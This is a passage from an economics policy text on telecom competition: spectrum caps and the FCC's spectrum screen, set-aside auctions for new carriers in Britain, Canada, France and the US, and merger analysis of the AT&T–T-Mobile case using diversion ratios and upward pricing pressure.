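Repeal of the cap probably explains only part of this, although the cap would certainly have complicated Cingular's purchase of AT&T Wireless. Where AT&T Wireless already held 45 MHz, even the temporary 55 MHz limit would have let Cingular keep only 10 MHz of its own. The firms would have had to sell licences in those markets, making the merger less attractive.

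The old cap would have been less of an obstacle to the merger of Sprint and Nextel, and might well have allowed it almost everywhere. If Sprint held a 30 MHz licence in some area, buying Nextel would have brought its total there to 40 MHz at most, because of the 10 MHz ceiling on SMR.

The cap had never guaranteed six carriers. It guaranteed only four, the number the country had by the end of 2005. Both mergers also had to clear review by the FCC and the Department of Justice. Ending the cap removed one obstacle, but the fall from six carriers to four also depended on how the two agencies used their remaining powers.

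### The spectrum screen and the low-band test

The FCC now reviews each deal separately and uses a spectrum screen to identify the areas that need close attention. It described the current version of the screen in its May 2026 decision on AT&T and EchoStar. For each county, the agency adds up the spectrum suitable for mobile service and available in the near term, then checks whether the buyer would hold about a third or more of it. In most of the country, the total is 1,123 MHz and the trigger is 385 MHz. In Alaska, Hawaii and the territories, where two of the mid-bands are not available, the total is 743 MHz and the trigger is 250 MHz.

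If the deal also transfers customers, the FCC applies a second test based on the HHI. It looks more closely at any market where the deal would raise the HHI by at least 100 points and leave it above 2,800, or raise it by at least 250 points regardless of the resulting level.

Unlike under the old cap, a buyer that crosses the screen may still get approval, and the trigger can rise as new bands come into use. The screen also implies fewer carriers. The 45 MHz cap was 25 percent of the spectrum it covered, whereas the 385 MHz trigger is 34 percent of 1,123 MHz. Three carriers could split all the suitable spectrum in a county equally, with about 374 MHz each, and none would reach the trigger.

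A total in megahertz counts all bands equally, although low-band spectrum is scarcer and reaches further. In 2014 the FCC therefore added an "enhanced factor" for frequencies below 1 GHz. If a deal would give the buyer about a third or more of that spectrum (now 68 of 204 MHz), the agency looks more closely at whether rivals would be shut out or face much higher costs. A buyer that already held a third before the deal faces a stricter test, under which the benefits must clearly outweigh the potential harms regardless of other factors.

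### AT&T and EchoStar

EchoStar, which was short of money, agreed in 2025 to sell AT&T all its licences in the 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz bands. The purchase would give AT&T up to 40 MHz more in each band, depending on the area, and up to 405 MHz in total, or 36 percent of the suitable spectrum. The FCC found that AT&T would reach the overall trigger in only 10 local market areas, which together have less than 1 percent of the US population.

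In low-band spectrum, by contrast, AT&T would reach that trigger in 354 areas with about 65 percent of the population, and the stricter test applied in 29 of them. The FCC replied that its screens are "not a hard cap" and then considered competition in each area.

The FCC looked mainly at AT&T's two national rivals. In all 354 areas, T-Mobile and Verizon had substantial low-band holdings and plenty of spectrum overall. In 349, both also had substantial 4G coverage, and at least one had started to offer 5G. Both had significant market shares in 317 areas. In the other 37, at least one did not, or the FCC lacked reliable figures. The agency concluded that the purchase was unlikely to stop rivals from expanding or to raise their costs much.

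The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, and two advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute, objected more broadly that the three national carriers were together accumulating too much spectrum and that the country was losing a possible fourth one. The FCC replied to the first point that it judges the particular deal and the markets it affects. On the second, it noted that EchoStar had about 7 million subscribers at the end of 2024, or 1.2 percent of the country's mobile connections, and served only 1.3 million of them on its own network in May 2025. Prices for wireless service had fallen by 3.6 percent in the year to March 2026, while EchoStar was cutting back that network.

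These are good reasons to think that customers lost little when EchoStar gave up its network. They are less relevant to whether another firm might someday want to build a network, since that firm would now have to find its spectrum elsewhere.

The case for approval was stronger on whether the spectrum would be used. The two firms said that the 3.45 GHz frequencies had been idle and that EchoStar could not afford to build further. Even Public Knowledge and the Open Technology Institute thought it better for AT&T to have the licences than for T-Mobile or Verizon to widen their lead. The FCC approved the sale in May 2026 and gave AT&T more time to build out the 600 MHz band, but set stricter deadlines than AT&T had proposed.

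### Caps that apply to an auction

When a regulator first sells a band, it can also limit how much each bidder may win. This is milder than reserving licences for new or small firms, because every carrier may still bid up to the limit.

The FCC set such a limit for the 3.45 GHz band, which is 100 MHz wide. No firm could hold more than 40 MHz of it in any area, so selling the whole band required at least three buyers. The limit expired on 4 January 2026, four years after the auction closed.

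AT&T asked for a waiver of the limit when it applied to buy EchoStar's licences in September 2025. The limit expired four months before the FCC decided, so AT&T no longer needed the waiver. The purchase would give AT&T as much as 100 MHz in some places, the entire band. A temporary limit can spread the first round of licences among carriers, but it does not keep them spread out for long if the smaller holders later need to sell.

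For its 2018 auction of frequencies at 2.3 and 3.4 GHz, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, set two caps that counted the spectrum bidders already held. No carrier could end up with more than 340 MHz of mobile spectrum, about 37 percent of the total Ofcom expected to be in use by 2020. The second cap limited each carrier to 255 MHz of spectrum that it could use immediately. BT, the owner of the carrier EE, was already at that limit, so it could not bid for the 2.3 GHz licences.

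The carrier Three wanted an overall cap of 30 percent and challenged Ofcom in court but lost. Three firms can hold all the spectrum under Ofcom's 37 percent cap, while a 30 percent cap requires at least four. Britain had four carriers at the time, so Ofcom's overall cap would not by itself have preserved them. It also applied only to what bidders won in the auction, not to later mergers.

### Where caps and screens fail

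A limit in megahertz goes out of date as regulators release more spectrum. If the FCC applied its old 45 MHz limit to today's 1,123 MHz, it would need 25 licence holders in each area to assign all of it. If it kept the limit but did not count the new bands, a carrier could buy as much of them as it liked. The FCC saw this problem in 1999 and planned to decide, each time it released a band, whether to count it and how far to raise the limit.

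A limit set as a share of available spectrum adjusts automatically as bands are added, but the FCC must still decide when a band counts as available. Counting another 100 MHz immediately raises a one-third threshold by about 33 MHz. If the FCC counts a band before most carriers can use it, a large carrier is allowed to buy more of the existing spectrum while its rivals are still waiting for the new frequencies.

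Counting all bands together can hide a carrier's strong position in some of them. After the EchoStar purchase, AT&T would hold at most 36 percent of the suitable spectrum in any area, but up to 54 percent (110 MHz) of the low-band spectrum. The overall screen alone would have missed nearly all the areas that the low-band test flagged.

The amount of spectrum a carrier holds also doesn't measure its share of customers. The two cellular licences in an area came to only 50 MHz, so one firm could have held both under the 55 MHz rural cap. But cellular carriers had about 86 percent of the country's mobile subscribers at the end of 1998, and in many rural areas nobody else offered service. The FCC therefore had to keep a separate rule against owning both licences.

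A different weakness of a threshold that only starts a review is that the review may nearly always end in approval. The FCC acknowledged that its staff had frequently approved deals that took the buyer past a third of the low-band spectrum. The agency also considers each purchase separately, so a series of acceptable deals can leave three firms with most of the spectrum even though no single deal looked decisive.

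The screen may be useful despite the list of approvals, because firms may drop a deal or leave out some licences to stay below a trigger, and those cases never reach a decision. A hard limit would also have had drawbacks here. If the FCC had forbidden any carrier to hold more than a third of the low bands, AT&T could not have bought some of EchoStar's 600 MHz licences in areas where most of the US population lives. T-Mobile and Verizon already had large low-band holdings in those areas, so the remaining buyers would have been regional carriers, cable companies and perhaps a new entrant. It is not clear that any of them would have paid for the spectrum and then built a network to use it.

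## Reserving spectrum for new carriers

Caps and screens limit what the largest carriers can buy, but they do not bring in new carriers. A regulator that wants another carrier can use a set-aside, which is spectrum in an auction that only new or small firms may bid for. It must decide how much to reserve, who may bid, whether to help with the price, when a winner may resell the spectrum, and what the winner must build. It must also decide whether the winner may use its rivals' networks while it builds its own.

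### Why newcomers lose open auctions

An auction normally gives a licence to the highest bidder, on the assumption that this firm has the best use for it. But an incumbent carrier may bid partly to keep out a new rival, a motive economists call foreclosure.

In the earlier Cournot example, with the fixed cost of a network at 200, three carriers earn a profit of 200 each. If a fourth enters, each earns 56. The newcomer will therefore bid at most 56 for a licence. Each incumbent would lose 144 if the newcomer won, so it would pay up to 144 for the licence even if it meant to leave the spectrum idle. The bids would not reflect the 248 that customers would gain from a fourth carrier, because customers do not bid.

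In *The Biggest Auction Ever*, Binmore and Klemperer (2001) argued that an auction is a market among carriers, in which consumers have no say. They were responding to officials who wanted the market to decide how many licences to issue. The two economists led the team that advised the British government on its auction of third-generation (3G) licences in 2000.

In the example, a fourth carrier would help customers but lower total welfare, so the example does not prove that a regulator should step in. Foreclosure also requires at least one incumbent to pay to keep the newcomer out, and each would rather that another incumbent paid.

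A determined incumbent may not have to pay much for a licence. When the FCC auctioned one for Los Angeles in the 1990s, the local telephone company, Pacific Bell, announced that it would not be beaten. It only had to top each rival bid by the minimum amount until the rivals gave up, and it got the licence cheaply. Preparing a bid is expensive, so firms that expect to lose this way may not enter the auction. Switzerland's 3G auction ended up with no more bidders than licences.

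### How much to reserve

Britain had four carriers in the late 1990s, and at first its engineers thought there was room for only four 3G licences. Binmore and Klemperer feared that no newcomer would bother to bid, so they designed an auction that ended in sealed bids to give newcomers a better chance. When the engineers found room for a fifth licence, the government switched to an ordinary ascending auction in which no firm could win more than one.

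The five licences could not be the same size, because the technical standard required blocks of 5 MHz. Two had 15 MHz in each direction (phone to mast and mast to phone) and three had 10 MHz. The government reserved the largest, licence A, for a newcomer. *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a study by Britain's National Audit Office, explains that with more spectrum, a newcomer could build fewer cells and sell spare capacity to resellers. Officials also considered six licences of 10 MHz each, but doubted that the country could support six carriers or that such small licences would be enough for video.

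Nine newcomers bid against the four incumbents. The prices below come from Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The last column gives the price per paired megahertz, counting one megahertz in each direction as one.

| Licence | Paired spectrum | Winner | Price (£m) | Price per paired MHz (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reserved) | 15 MHz | TIW | 4,384.7 | 292 |
| B | 15 MHz | Vodafone | 5,964.0 | 398 |
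| C | 10 MHz | BT | 4,030.1 | 403 |
| D | 10 MHz | One2One | 4,003.6 | 400 |
| E | 10 MHz | Orange | 4,095.0 | 410 |

The newcomer paid over £100 million less per paired megahertz than any incumbent. Its licence soon became the basis of the carrier Three, owned by the Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa.

The extra size may have been unnecessary. Most of the newcomers also bid extensively on the smaller licences, and the National Audit Office concluded that they had not considered a large one essential. The main attraction was probably that there was one more licence than there were incumbents, which guaranteed that a newcomer would win. Binmore and Klemperer contrast this with the Dutch auction later that year, which offered only as many licences as there were incumbents and had little competition and low prices.

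Canada reserved a larger share in 2008, when it had three national carriers, Rogers, Bell and Telus. It set aside 40 of the 105 MHz it was auctioning, or 38 percent (Industry Canada 2008). But newcomers also had to compete with incumbents that already held spectrum. Industry Canada, the ministry in charge, had calculated that the set-aside would be less than 14 percent of all the mobile spectrum in use after the auction (Industry Canada 2007).

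The ministry also split the reserved 40 MHz into one block of 20 MHz and two of 10 MHz, so up to three newcomers could win reserved spectrum in the same city, two of them with only 10 MHz each. As a result, Canada got more entrants than Britain did, but they were weaker.

### Who may bid

The most restrictive eligibility rule in these cases applied to the American C block, 30 MHz of the PCS spectrum that the FCC auctioned in the mid-1990s. Bidders needed annual revenues below $125 million and total assets below $500 million (Fusco 2000, *Two-Steppin' With the FCC*). Congress had told the agency to avoid concentrating licences excessively and to spread them among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses. Those aims can conflict because a national network costs billions of dollars, so a rule that admits only small firms excludes most of those that could afford to build one.

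Canada admitted any firm with less than 10 percent of national wireless revenue. That let in start-ups, but also cable companies such as Videotron and Shaw, which already had customers, shops and cash. A winner kept its status as a new entrant for the life of the licence, even if it grew past 10 percent (Fasken Martineau's *Industry Canada releases auction policy framework for advanced wireless services spectrum*). Britain excluded only the four incumbents, which let in large companies such as Hutchison, which had built up Orange in Britain before selling its stake in 1999.

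In the US incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC bought frequencies around 600 MHz from television stations and sold 70 MHz of them to carriers. It reserved up to 30 MHz in each area, mainly for firms that held less than 45 MHz of low-band spectrum there. The reserve took effect only once the bids reached a revenue target, which limited its cost to the government.

This rule kept AT&T and Verizon out of the reserve in most large markets but admitted T-Mobile, a national carrier short of low-band spectrum. The auction did more to strengthen T-Mobile, the third carrier, than to create a fourth. T-Mobile spent about $8 billion and won 45 percent of all the spectrum sold in the auction. The satellite television company DISH spent $6.2 billion, but its parent, EchoStar, later included those licences in its sale to AT&T.

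### Discounts and loans

A newcomer that is eligible to bid may still be unable to pay. The FCC gave small C-block bidders a discount and let them pay in instalments over the ten-year licence, with a tenth of the price due at the start.

Instalments can distort the bidding badly if a winner can stop paying and return the licence. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth either 150 or 30, with equal chances, for an average of 90. A bidder that must pay in full will offer up to 90. One that pays a tenth now and can return the licence instead of paying the rest will offer up to about 136. It gains about 14 if the licence proves to be worth 150, and otherwise returns it and loses the deposit of about 14. Firms with little else to lose can therefore outbid careful ones, as Binmore and Klemperer warned when they described such purchases as an "option to buy".

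NextWave, a company formed for the auction, won 63 C-block licences in 1996 with bids of $4.74 billion. It and many of the other winners then had trouble raising money. The FCC suspended payments in 1997 and offered ways to restructure the debt, but would not let anyone keep a licence for less than the full bid. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 without resuming payment.

A bankruptcy court ruled that the licences had been worth only about $1 billion when NextWave signed for them, and that NextWave could keep them for that amount. An appeals court reversed the decision. NextWave then offered to settle its debt in full, but the FCC replied that the licences had already been cancelled automatically under its rules, and auctioned the spectrum again. In January 2001 the new bids totalled $15.85 billion. These figures are from the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *FCC v. NextWave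 and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, which argued that a licence condition is regulatory and not an ordinary debt.

In January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled against the government by 8 votes to 1, holding that bankruptcy law forbids the FCC to revoke a bankrupt firm's licences because it has missed its payments (UPI 2003). Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, asked why the government alone should be unable to repossess something when the buyer stops paying. The winners of the second auction did not get the licences, and the spectrum, which the FCC had reserved for small firms, lay largely idle for years. NextWave settled with the FCC in 2004, and two of the biggest carriers, Cingular and Verizon, bought most of the licences it kept.

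The large bids in the second auction are not evidence that the first bidders had valued the spectrum correctly. NextWave bid before lenders lost confidence in C-block firms, and the large carriers bid in 2001 for spectrum that fitted into their existing networks. The case does show that a regulator that sells on credit becomes a lender, and may have to wait with the other creditors if the buyer goes bankrupt.

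Britain ruled out discounts for newcomers and required deposits of £50 million, rising to £100 million. Binmore and Klemperer thought even these deposits were too small for bids of several billion pounds, but every winner paid in full within days of receiving its licence. France invited business plans for a fourth 3G licence instead of holding an auction, and in 2010 awarded the licence to a newcomer, Free Mobile, part of the broadband company Iliad, for €240 million. This was a modest discount, since Orange and SFR each paid about €300 million that year for the same amount of spectrum in the same band.

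South Korea also had an underfunded auction winner in 2024. The government had taken back 800 MHz of spectrum at 28 GHz, a very short-range band, from the three incumbents because they had not built enough base stations, and it offered the spectrum only to newcomers. Stage X, a consortium led by a reseller, made the winning bid in January, 430 billion won (about $320 million), which was nearly six times the minimum price. The high price probably made it harder for Stage X to find investors. By June the ministry had found that the consortium had not raised the 205 billion won of capital it had promised, and in July the ministry cancelled the award. Because the ministry had not yet assigned the frequencies, it avoided a dispute like NextWave's, but the country still had only three carriers.

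### When a winner may sell

A regulator can bar the resale of reserved spectrum to incumbents, so that firms do not buy it cheaply and immediately resell it to them. Canada's bar lasted five years, half the licence term (Industry Canada's *Licensing Framework for the Auction for Spectrum Licences for Advanced Wireless Services* (2007)). But a bar also makes a licence worse security for a loan, because if the entrant fails, its lenders cannot sell the spectrum to the firms that would pay most for it.

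The 2008 auction raised almost C$4.3 billion, including C$2.6 billion from Rogers, Telus and Bell. Among the newcomers, Videotron spent C$554.5 million, Globalive C$442.1 million and Data & Audio-Visual Enterprises C$243.2 million (Telecompaper's *Canada raises CAD 4.3 bln in spectrum auction*). Globalive launched Wind Mobile in late 2009, and Data & Audio-Visual launched Mobilicity in 2010. Rogers responded with a discount brand, Chatr.

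Most of the important sales came when the five years were ending. Shaw had bought reserved licences but decided in 2011 not to build a conventional mobile network. In 2013 it gave Rogers an option to buy them, and the government approved the sale in 2015. The government stopped Telus from buying Mobilicity in 2013, and Mobilicity then sought protection from its creditors. Rogers bought Mobilicity in 2015 and passed some of the spectrum to Wind.

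Wind survived partly because the government reserved spectrum again. In a 2015 auction, it set aside 30 of the 50 MHz for newcomers (RCR Wireless News' *Canada AWS-3 spectrum auction lasts 1 day, generates $1.67B in total bids*). Mobilicity, Wind's most likely rival for the reserved licences, dropped out, and Wind got three licences covering 18 million people for $44.7 million, or about $2.50 per person (PhoneArena's *They’re auctioning spectrum in Canada*). Shaw, which had earlier sold its own reserved licences to an incumbent, bought Wind the next year for C$1.6 billion and renamed it Freedom Mobile.

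In 2021 Rogers agreed to buy Shaw for C$26 billion, including debt. To prevent Rogers from acquiring Freedom, the firms arranged to sell it to Videotron for C$2.85 billion. Canada's Competition Bureau still opposed the merger but lost before the Competition Tribunal, and both sales closed in April 2023. This time the government barred Videotron from transferring Freedom's licences for ten years. Videotron's parent company had about 4.1 million mobile lines by the end of 2024.

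The set-aside therefore left Canada with a stronger fourth carrier in several provinces, but this took fifteen years, a second set-aside and repeated decisions about acquisitions. The five-year bar delayed sales to incumbents but did little to prevent them. Freedom stayed independent of the three national carriers well after the bar had expired because the authorities would probably not have let Rogers keep it.

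### Building a network and borrowing one

Regulators usually set a coverage deadline so that the winner cannot hold the spectrum unused and wait for its price to rise. Britain required all five 3G licensees to cover 80 percent of the population by 2007. Hutchison planned to spend £5 billion on its network, more than it had paid for the licence (South China Morning Post's *Ringing tills*). Canada used roll-out targets mainly to decide whether to renew a licence or extend an entrant's roaming rights.

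Roaming lets a carrier's customers use another carrier's network where their own has no coverage. A new carrier's network works in only a few cities at first, while its rivals' phones work nearly everywhere. Roaming lets the new carrier sell national service from the first day, but it also reduces the carrier's reason to build its own network and makes it depend on a competitor for part of its service.

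Roaming mattered enough to the British incumbents One2One and Orange that they went to court to stop the government from requiring them to provide it. They won at first, but a higher court later reversed the ruling. Binmore and Klemperer did not know whether any newcomer would bid without roaming. The problem went away when BT and Vodafone offered it voluntarily.

In Canada, incumbents had to let new entrants roam on their networks within the entrants' own licence areas for five years, and for five more if a national entrant met its roll-out targets. Incumbents also had to share towers. But the government left the roaming price to negotiation, with arbitration if talks failed. New entrants therefore had to bargain with firms that would gain if the entrants failed. Parliament capped the rates in 2014.

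France made the strongest use of roaming. Free Mobile launched in January 2012 with its own network covering just over a quarter of the population, and rented coverage elsewhere from Orange. Between late 2011 and the end of 2014, it averaged 380 of its own 3G antenna sites per region, compared with 1,330 for Orange. By then it had about a fifth of the country's subscribers. The regulator required it to cover 90 percent of the population by 2018 and to phase out its use of Orange's network.

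### What Free Mobile changed

The best evidence on the effects of an entrant licence comes from France. *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion* (Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, 2018) studies how Free's arrival affected customers and how the three incumbents responded. Shortly before Free launched, each incumbent created what economists call a fighting brand, in this case a low-cost brand sold online without a long contract. These were Sosh (Orange), Red (SFR) and B&You (Bouygues). Over the study period, the average customer paid €11.53 a month at Free, about €16 at the fighting brands, and €26 to €32 at the incumbents' main brands.

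The three economists used data on about 6,000 consumers, grouped into 13 regions, from the end of 2011 to the end of 2014. They first estimated how customers weighed price against network quality and the size of their call and data allowances. They then inferred the cost of supplying each service from the prices that carriers chose. With this model, they could remove the fighting brands, remove Free, let the remaining firms reset their prices, and compare the result with what had happened.

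| Source of change, 2012–14 (€ million) | Consumers | Carriers and resellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free's own plans | +2,270 | −1,204 | +1,066 |
| Incumbents' and resellers' price changes | +854 | −698 | +156 |
| Fighting brands | +1,439 | −340 | +1,099 |
| All | +4,562 | −2,241 | +2,321 |

Consumers gained about €4.6 billion, or 7.7 percent of the industry's retail sales. Half of that came from the availability of Free's plans and nearly a third from the fighting brands. Price changes at existing brands and resellers contributed less than a fifth. Orange's prices were only 1.3 percent lower than they would have been without Free, and Bouygues' were slightly higher. Measuring the effect of entry by the incumbents' main tariffs would therefore have missed most of it.

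Bourreau and colleagues estimate that, even without Free, each incumbent would have gained from launching a low-cost brand alone, because it would have taken so many customers from the other two. They therefore reject the explanation that losing main-brand customers to a low-cost brand made such a brand unprofitable until Free began taking those customers anyway. They found no level of running costs that could explain both why the incumbents had no low-cost brands before Free and why all three launched them afterwards.

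Their explanation is tacit collusion over the range of products. As an invented example, suppose that before entry each of the three incumbents earns 100 a year while none offers a cheap brand. An incumbent that launches one earns 110 in the first year, then 90 a year once the others follow. It gains 10 now and loses 10 in every later year. If it values each year's profit at 80 percent of the previous year's, those later losses are worth 40 today, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't launch the brand.

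Suppose that after entry an existing carrier earns 70 a year by holding back its cheap brand, 85 in the year it launches alone, and 68 a year after the others follow. Launching now gains it 15 at once and loses it only 2 in each later year, and those later losses are worth 8 today. It therefore launches, and so do the others. In the real estimates, too, entry lowered the profit from holding back and made the arrangement harder to maintain, provided that the cost of running a cheap brand lay within certain limits.

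This evidence is indirect because it concerns the firms' incentives rather than any agreement between them. Bourreau and colleagues say it does not imply illegal conduct. But it fits some other facts. France's competition authority had fined the same three firms €534 million in 2005 for sharing information and agreeing to stabilise their market shares. In 20 of the 23 other rich countries where the economists found such brands, the first had appeared before 2011.

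That last fact also weakens the estimate of the gain a little. If cheap brands were spreading everywhere, they might have reached France within a few years without Free. In that case Free's entry only brought them forward, and the study overstates the gain from entry. The total of €2.3 billion also leaves out the fixed costs of Free's network and of the fighting brands, so the gain to society was smaller, though the gain to consumers does not depend on those costs.

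Free, which France had licensed as its fourth carrier, had more than 15 million mobile subscribers there by 2025. In October of that year its parent company, Iliad, joined Bouygues and Orange in a €17 billion offer for most of SFR. The deal would have returned France to three carriers, but SFR's owner rejected that offer.

### What a set-aside costs

Reserving spectrum usually lowers its price, because the richest bidders cannot compete for it. In Britain's 2013 auction of fourth-generation (4G) licences, Ofcom's first objective was to keep at least four national carriers with enough spectrum to sell wholesale service, according to the National Audit Office's *4G radio spectrum auction* (2015). Ofcom feared that Three, the newcomer of 2000 and still the smallest carrier, would be outbid, so it reserved some spectrum for Three or a new entrant. Three won it for £225 million.

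The Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, calculated that the auction would have raised £159 million more without the reserve if every firm had bid the same way (WiredGov's *4G radio spectrum auction*). Britain had 83 million mobile connections in 2013, so the loss was £1.92 per connection, or 25 pence a year when spread over ten years at 5 percent interest.

The government has to replace the lost money with taxes, which discourage some work and investment. Binmore and Klemperer give a typical estimate of 33 pence of harm for each pound raised. Including this harm brings the full cost to £211 million, or just under 3 pence per connection a month. A customer with a £15 monthly bill would save that much if keeping Three competitive made prices 0.2 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

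That is a low threshold, and it would still be low if the lost revenue were several times the estimate. The estimate could also be too high. O2 paid £550 million for twice as much of the same band, equivalent to £275 million for the amount Three got, which suggests a discount closer to £50 million. However, the calculation leaves out the other carriers' lost profits, which a regulator concerned with total welfare would count. It also assumes that Three would have been a weaker competitor without the reserve, which is plausible but impossible to observe.

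The reserve of 2000 was much more expensive. If licence A had sold for as much as licence B, the government would have received another £1.6 billion, or about £40 for each of the 40 million mobile phones then in Britain. But this assumes that the same firms would have bid without the reserve. The fifth licence attracted nine newcomers, whose bids pushed up what the incumbents paid for the other four. The British approach probably raised more money than selling four licences to four incumbents would have.

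### Speculators and weak firms

The large carriers have long argued that set-asides are unfair and wasteful. Verizon said in 2000 that the FCC should not decide which companies could enter "the auction room". In their view, cheap licences attract speculators who plan to resell them and firms that would use the spectrum less efficiently than an incumbent.

The cases give this objection some support. NextWave made its money by selling licences, and Shaw sold its reserved spectrum to Rogers without building a mobile network on it. In Britain, TIW won a licence for £4.4 billion. Within months, Hutchison sold part of its holding to Dutch and Japanese carriers at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion. Binmore and Klemperer took this as a sign that the winner had not overpaid. A critic could equally conclude that the government had given away £1.6 billion, although the value of 3G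 licences fell soon afterwards. The National Audit Office also accepted that giving the most spectrum to a firm with no customers was technically inefficient, since much of it would be unused at first.

Defenders reply that an incumbent's higher bid does not prove that it would use the spectrum better, because part of the bid may be what it would pay to keep a rival out. BT's bids suggest that it valued licence A more highly than the newcomer did. BT could have used the extra spectrum to serve millions of existing customers, but it also stood to gain if the fifth carrier had less spectrum, and its bids do not show how much each motive contributed. British officials also favoured a newcomer because four incumbents with profitable older networks might be slow to launch 3G.

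Bids cannot settle the question, so the entrants' later records are better evidence, though there are few entrants to compare. Free and Videotron, which both lasted and grew, already sold broadband to millions of households, had income, and could offer mobile service to existing customers. NextWave, Mobilicity and Stage X had little besides their licences or plans, and none became a lasting carrier. Wind was also a start-up, and it survived only under new owners.

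A regulator can deter most speculators by demanding full payment, proof of capital and a network by a fixed date. Making an entrant profitable is harder. Hutchison paid in full, built a national network and won reserved spectrum for a second time in 2013, yet in 2021 its carrier, Three, was still one of Britain's two weak carriers. Three merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025, 25 years after the auction that made room for a fifth carrier.

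## Testing a merger that would leave three carriers

When two of a country's four carriers want to merge, as Vodafone and Three did in Britain, the authority has to predict how the market would develop with three carriers and with four, then compare the two. American and European authorities do this in much the same way. They define the market, measure how concentrated it would become, and estimate how much competition between the two firms would be lost. They then ask whether the remaining carriers might collude, whether cost savings would outweigh the harm, and how the two firms would fare without the merger. AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile in 2011 illustrates these steps well because the Justice Department's complaint and much of the FCC staff's analysis are public.

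### Defining the market

Authorities usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm sells every product in a group and ask whether it could profitably raise prices by a small but significant amount, typically 5 percent. If it would lose too many customers, the group is too narrow, and they add the next closest substitute.

In *United States of America v. AT&T Inc. et al* (2011), the Department of Justice argued that mobile service passed this test because customers cannot take a landline with them. It treated contracts with businesses and governments, worth more than $40 billion a year, as a separate market because these buyers invite bids and need national coverage.

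The geographic market was harder to define. People buy service where they live and work, so the department counted 97 of the 100 largest licence areas as local markets. But each of the four national carriers charged the same prices across the country, so the department also looked at competition nationally. AT&T could not easily object, because less than three years earlier it had written in another merger review that "the predominant forces driving competition among wireless carriers operate at the national level".

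Defining the market as local or national affected how strong the smaller carriers looked. AT&T's *Answer* to the original complaint pointed out that more than 90 percent of Americans could choose from at least five providers. But no regional carrier had more than 3 percent of the national market, and all of them had to rent coverage from the big four in most of the country. AT&T had once called the prices of a regional carrier it was buying "an inconsequential factor" in AT&T's own decisions.

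### Shares and the presumption of harm

In 2011 American authorities presumed that a merger would increase market power if it raised the HHI by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500. The Justice Department estimated that AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile would raise the national HHI by nearly 700 points, to more than 3,100. AT&T had 98.6 million connections and T-Mobile had 33.6 million. If the country had about 310 million connections, their shares were 31.8 and 10.8 percent, and the merger would raise the HHI by twice the product of those shares, or 687 points. In at least 15 local areas, including Dallas, Houston and Seattle, the merged firm would have had more than half of all customers.

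In 2023 the authorities lowered the thresholds to an increase of 100 points and a level of 1,800. The Congressional Research Service (2024) links this change to their greater attention to market structure. Neither the old nor the new thresholds do much to separate harmful four-to-three mergers from harmless ones. Even three carriers of equal size have an index of 3,333, so every merger that leaves three ends above both levels. A merger between two carriers with only 10 percent of the market each would add 200 points to the index. The firms may rebut the presumption, so its main effect is to make them respond with evidence.

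Truth on the Market's blog post *Top Ten Lines in the FCC's Staff Analysis and Findings* (2011) accused the FCC's staff of relying on market concentration when direct evidence on pricing power supported the opposite conclusion. The staff did rely on concentration, but they also tried to measure how closely AT&T and T-Mobile competed.

### How closely the two carriers compete

The usual measure is the diversion ratio, the fraction of customers leaving one merging carrier after a price rise who would move to the other. If 100 customers leave carrier A and 25 of them go to carrier B, the ratio from A to B is 0.25.

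The simplest estimate comes from assuming that customers who leave a carrier divide among the remaining ones in proportion to market share. On the shares above, T-Mobile would get 10.8/(100 − 31.8), or 16 percent, of the customers who left AT&T. AT&T would get 31.8/(100 − 10.8), or 36 percent, of those who left T-Mobile.

FCC staff had better data, because American customers can keep their phone number when they switch carriers, and the carriers record each transfer. More customers moved between AT&T and T-Mobile, in both directions, than market shares implied. The staff thought the two networks' shared technology might explain this. Transfer records also have weaknesses, since they include people who switch for any reason, such as a new job, and miss those who change their number.

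They also miss people who give up mobile service altogether. AT&T's economists assumed that 40 percent of the customers lost to a price rise would do so, which would reduce a diversion ratio from 0.25 to 0.15. The staff rejected this assumption after reading the two carriers' own surveys of departing customers, very few of whom went without a mobile phone.

To check whether customers responded to prices, the staff looked at two price cuts in 2009. In October, T-Mobile halved the price of an unlimited calling plan, from $99.99 to $49.99, and transfers from AT&T rose sharply. A few months earlier, the regional carrier MetroPCS had cut an unlimited plan from $45 to $40, and AT&T's customers had hardly reacted. The staff concluded, probably correctly, that T-Mobile was the closer rival. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a $50 cut should attract more customers than a $5 cut.

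### The incentive to raise prices

Farrell and Shapiro (2010), in *Antitrust Evaluation of Horizontal Mergers*, proposed a way to combine diversion with profit margins. Their measure, upward pricing pressure, estimates how much a merger raises a firm's incentive to increase prices:

Pressure on A's price = (diversion from A to B × B's margin per customer) − A's cost saving per customer

Suppose two carriers, A and B, each charge 40 a month and have unit costs of 24. Their diversion ratio is 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the customers who leave either carrier go to the other. Before the merger, A loses its whole margin of 16 whenever a customer leaves. After the merger, the shared owner recovers an average of 0.25 × 16 = 4 of that through B. The net loss falls to 12, so a higher price is more attractive. This upward pricing pressure of 4 is 10 percent of the price.

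If the merger also cuts A's unit cost by 10 percent, or 2.4, the pressure falls to 1.6. With a diversion ratio of 0.15, the pressure would have been only 2.4, and the saving would have cancelled it. The result depends on the diversion ratio, which is why AT&T and the FCC's staff argued over how many people would give up their phones.

If both carriers' costs fall by the same amount, the saving must be larger than 4 to cancel the full pressure of 4, because B's margin also grows, raising the profit on each customer who moves to B. The saving x has to satisfy x = 0.25 × (16 + x), which gives 5.33, or 22 percent of unit cost.

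Economists sometimes regard a merger as unlikely to raise prices if the upward pricing pressure, before any cost savings, is below 5 percent of the price. The FCC's staff found that the pressure was above 5 percent for AT&T and well above it for T-Mobile. Unit costs would have had to fall by 25 percent at AT&T and 57 percent at T-Mobile to cancel it. Richard Schmalensee (2009), in *Should New Merger Guidelines Give UPP Market Definition?*, welcomed the new measure as a significant contribution but warned that it needed care and common sense. The measure leaves out, for example, new entry, better quality and the reactions of rivals.

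### Simulating the merger

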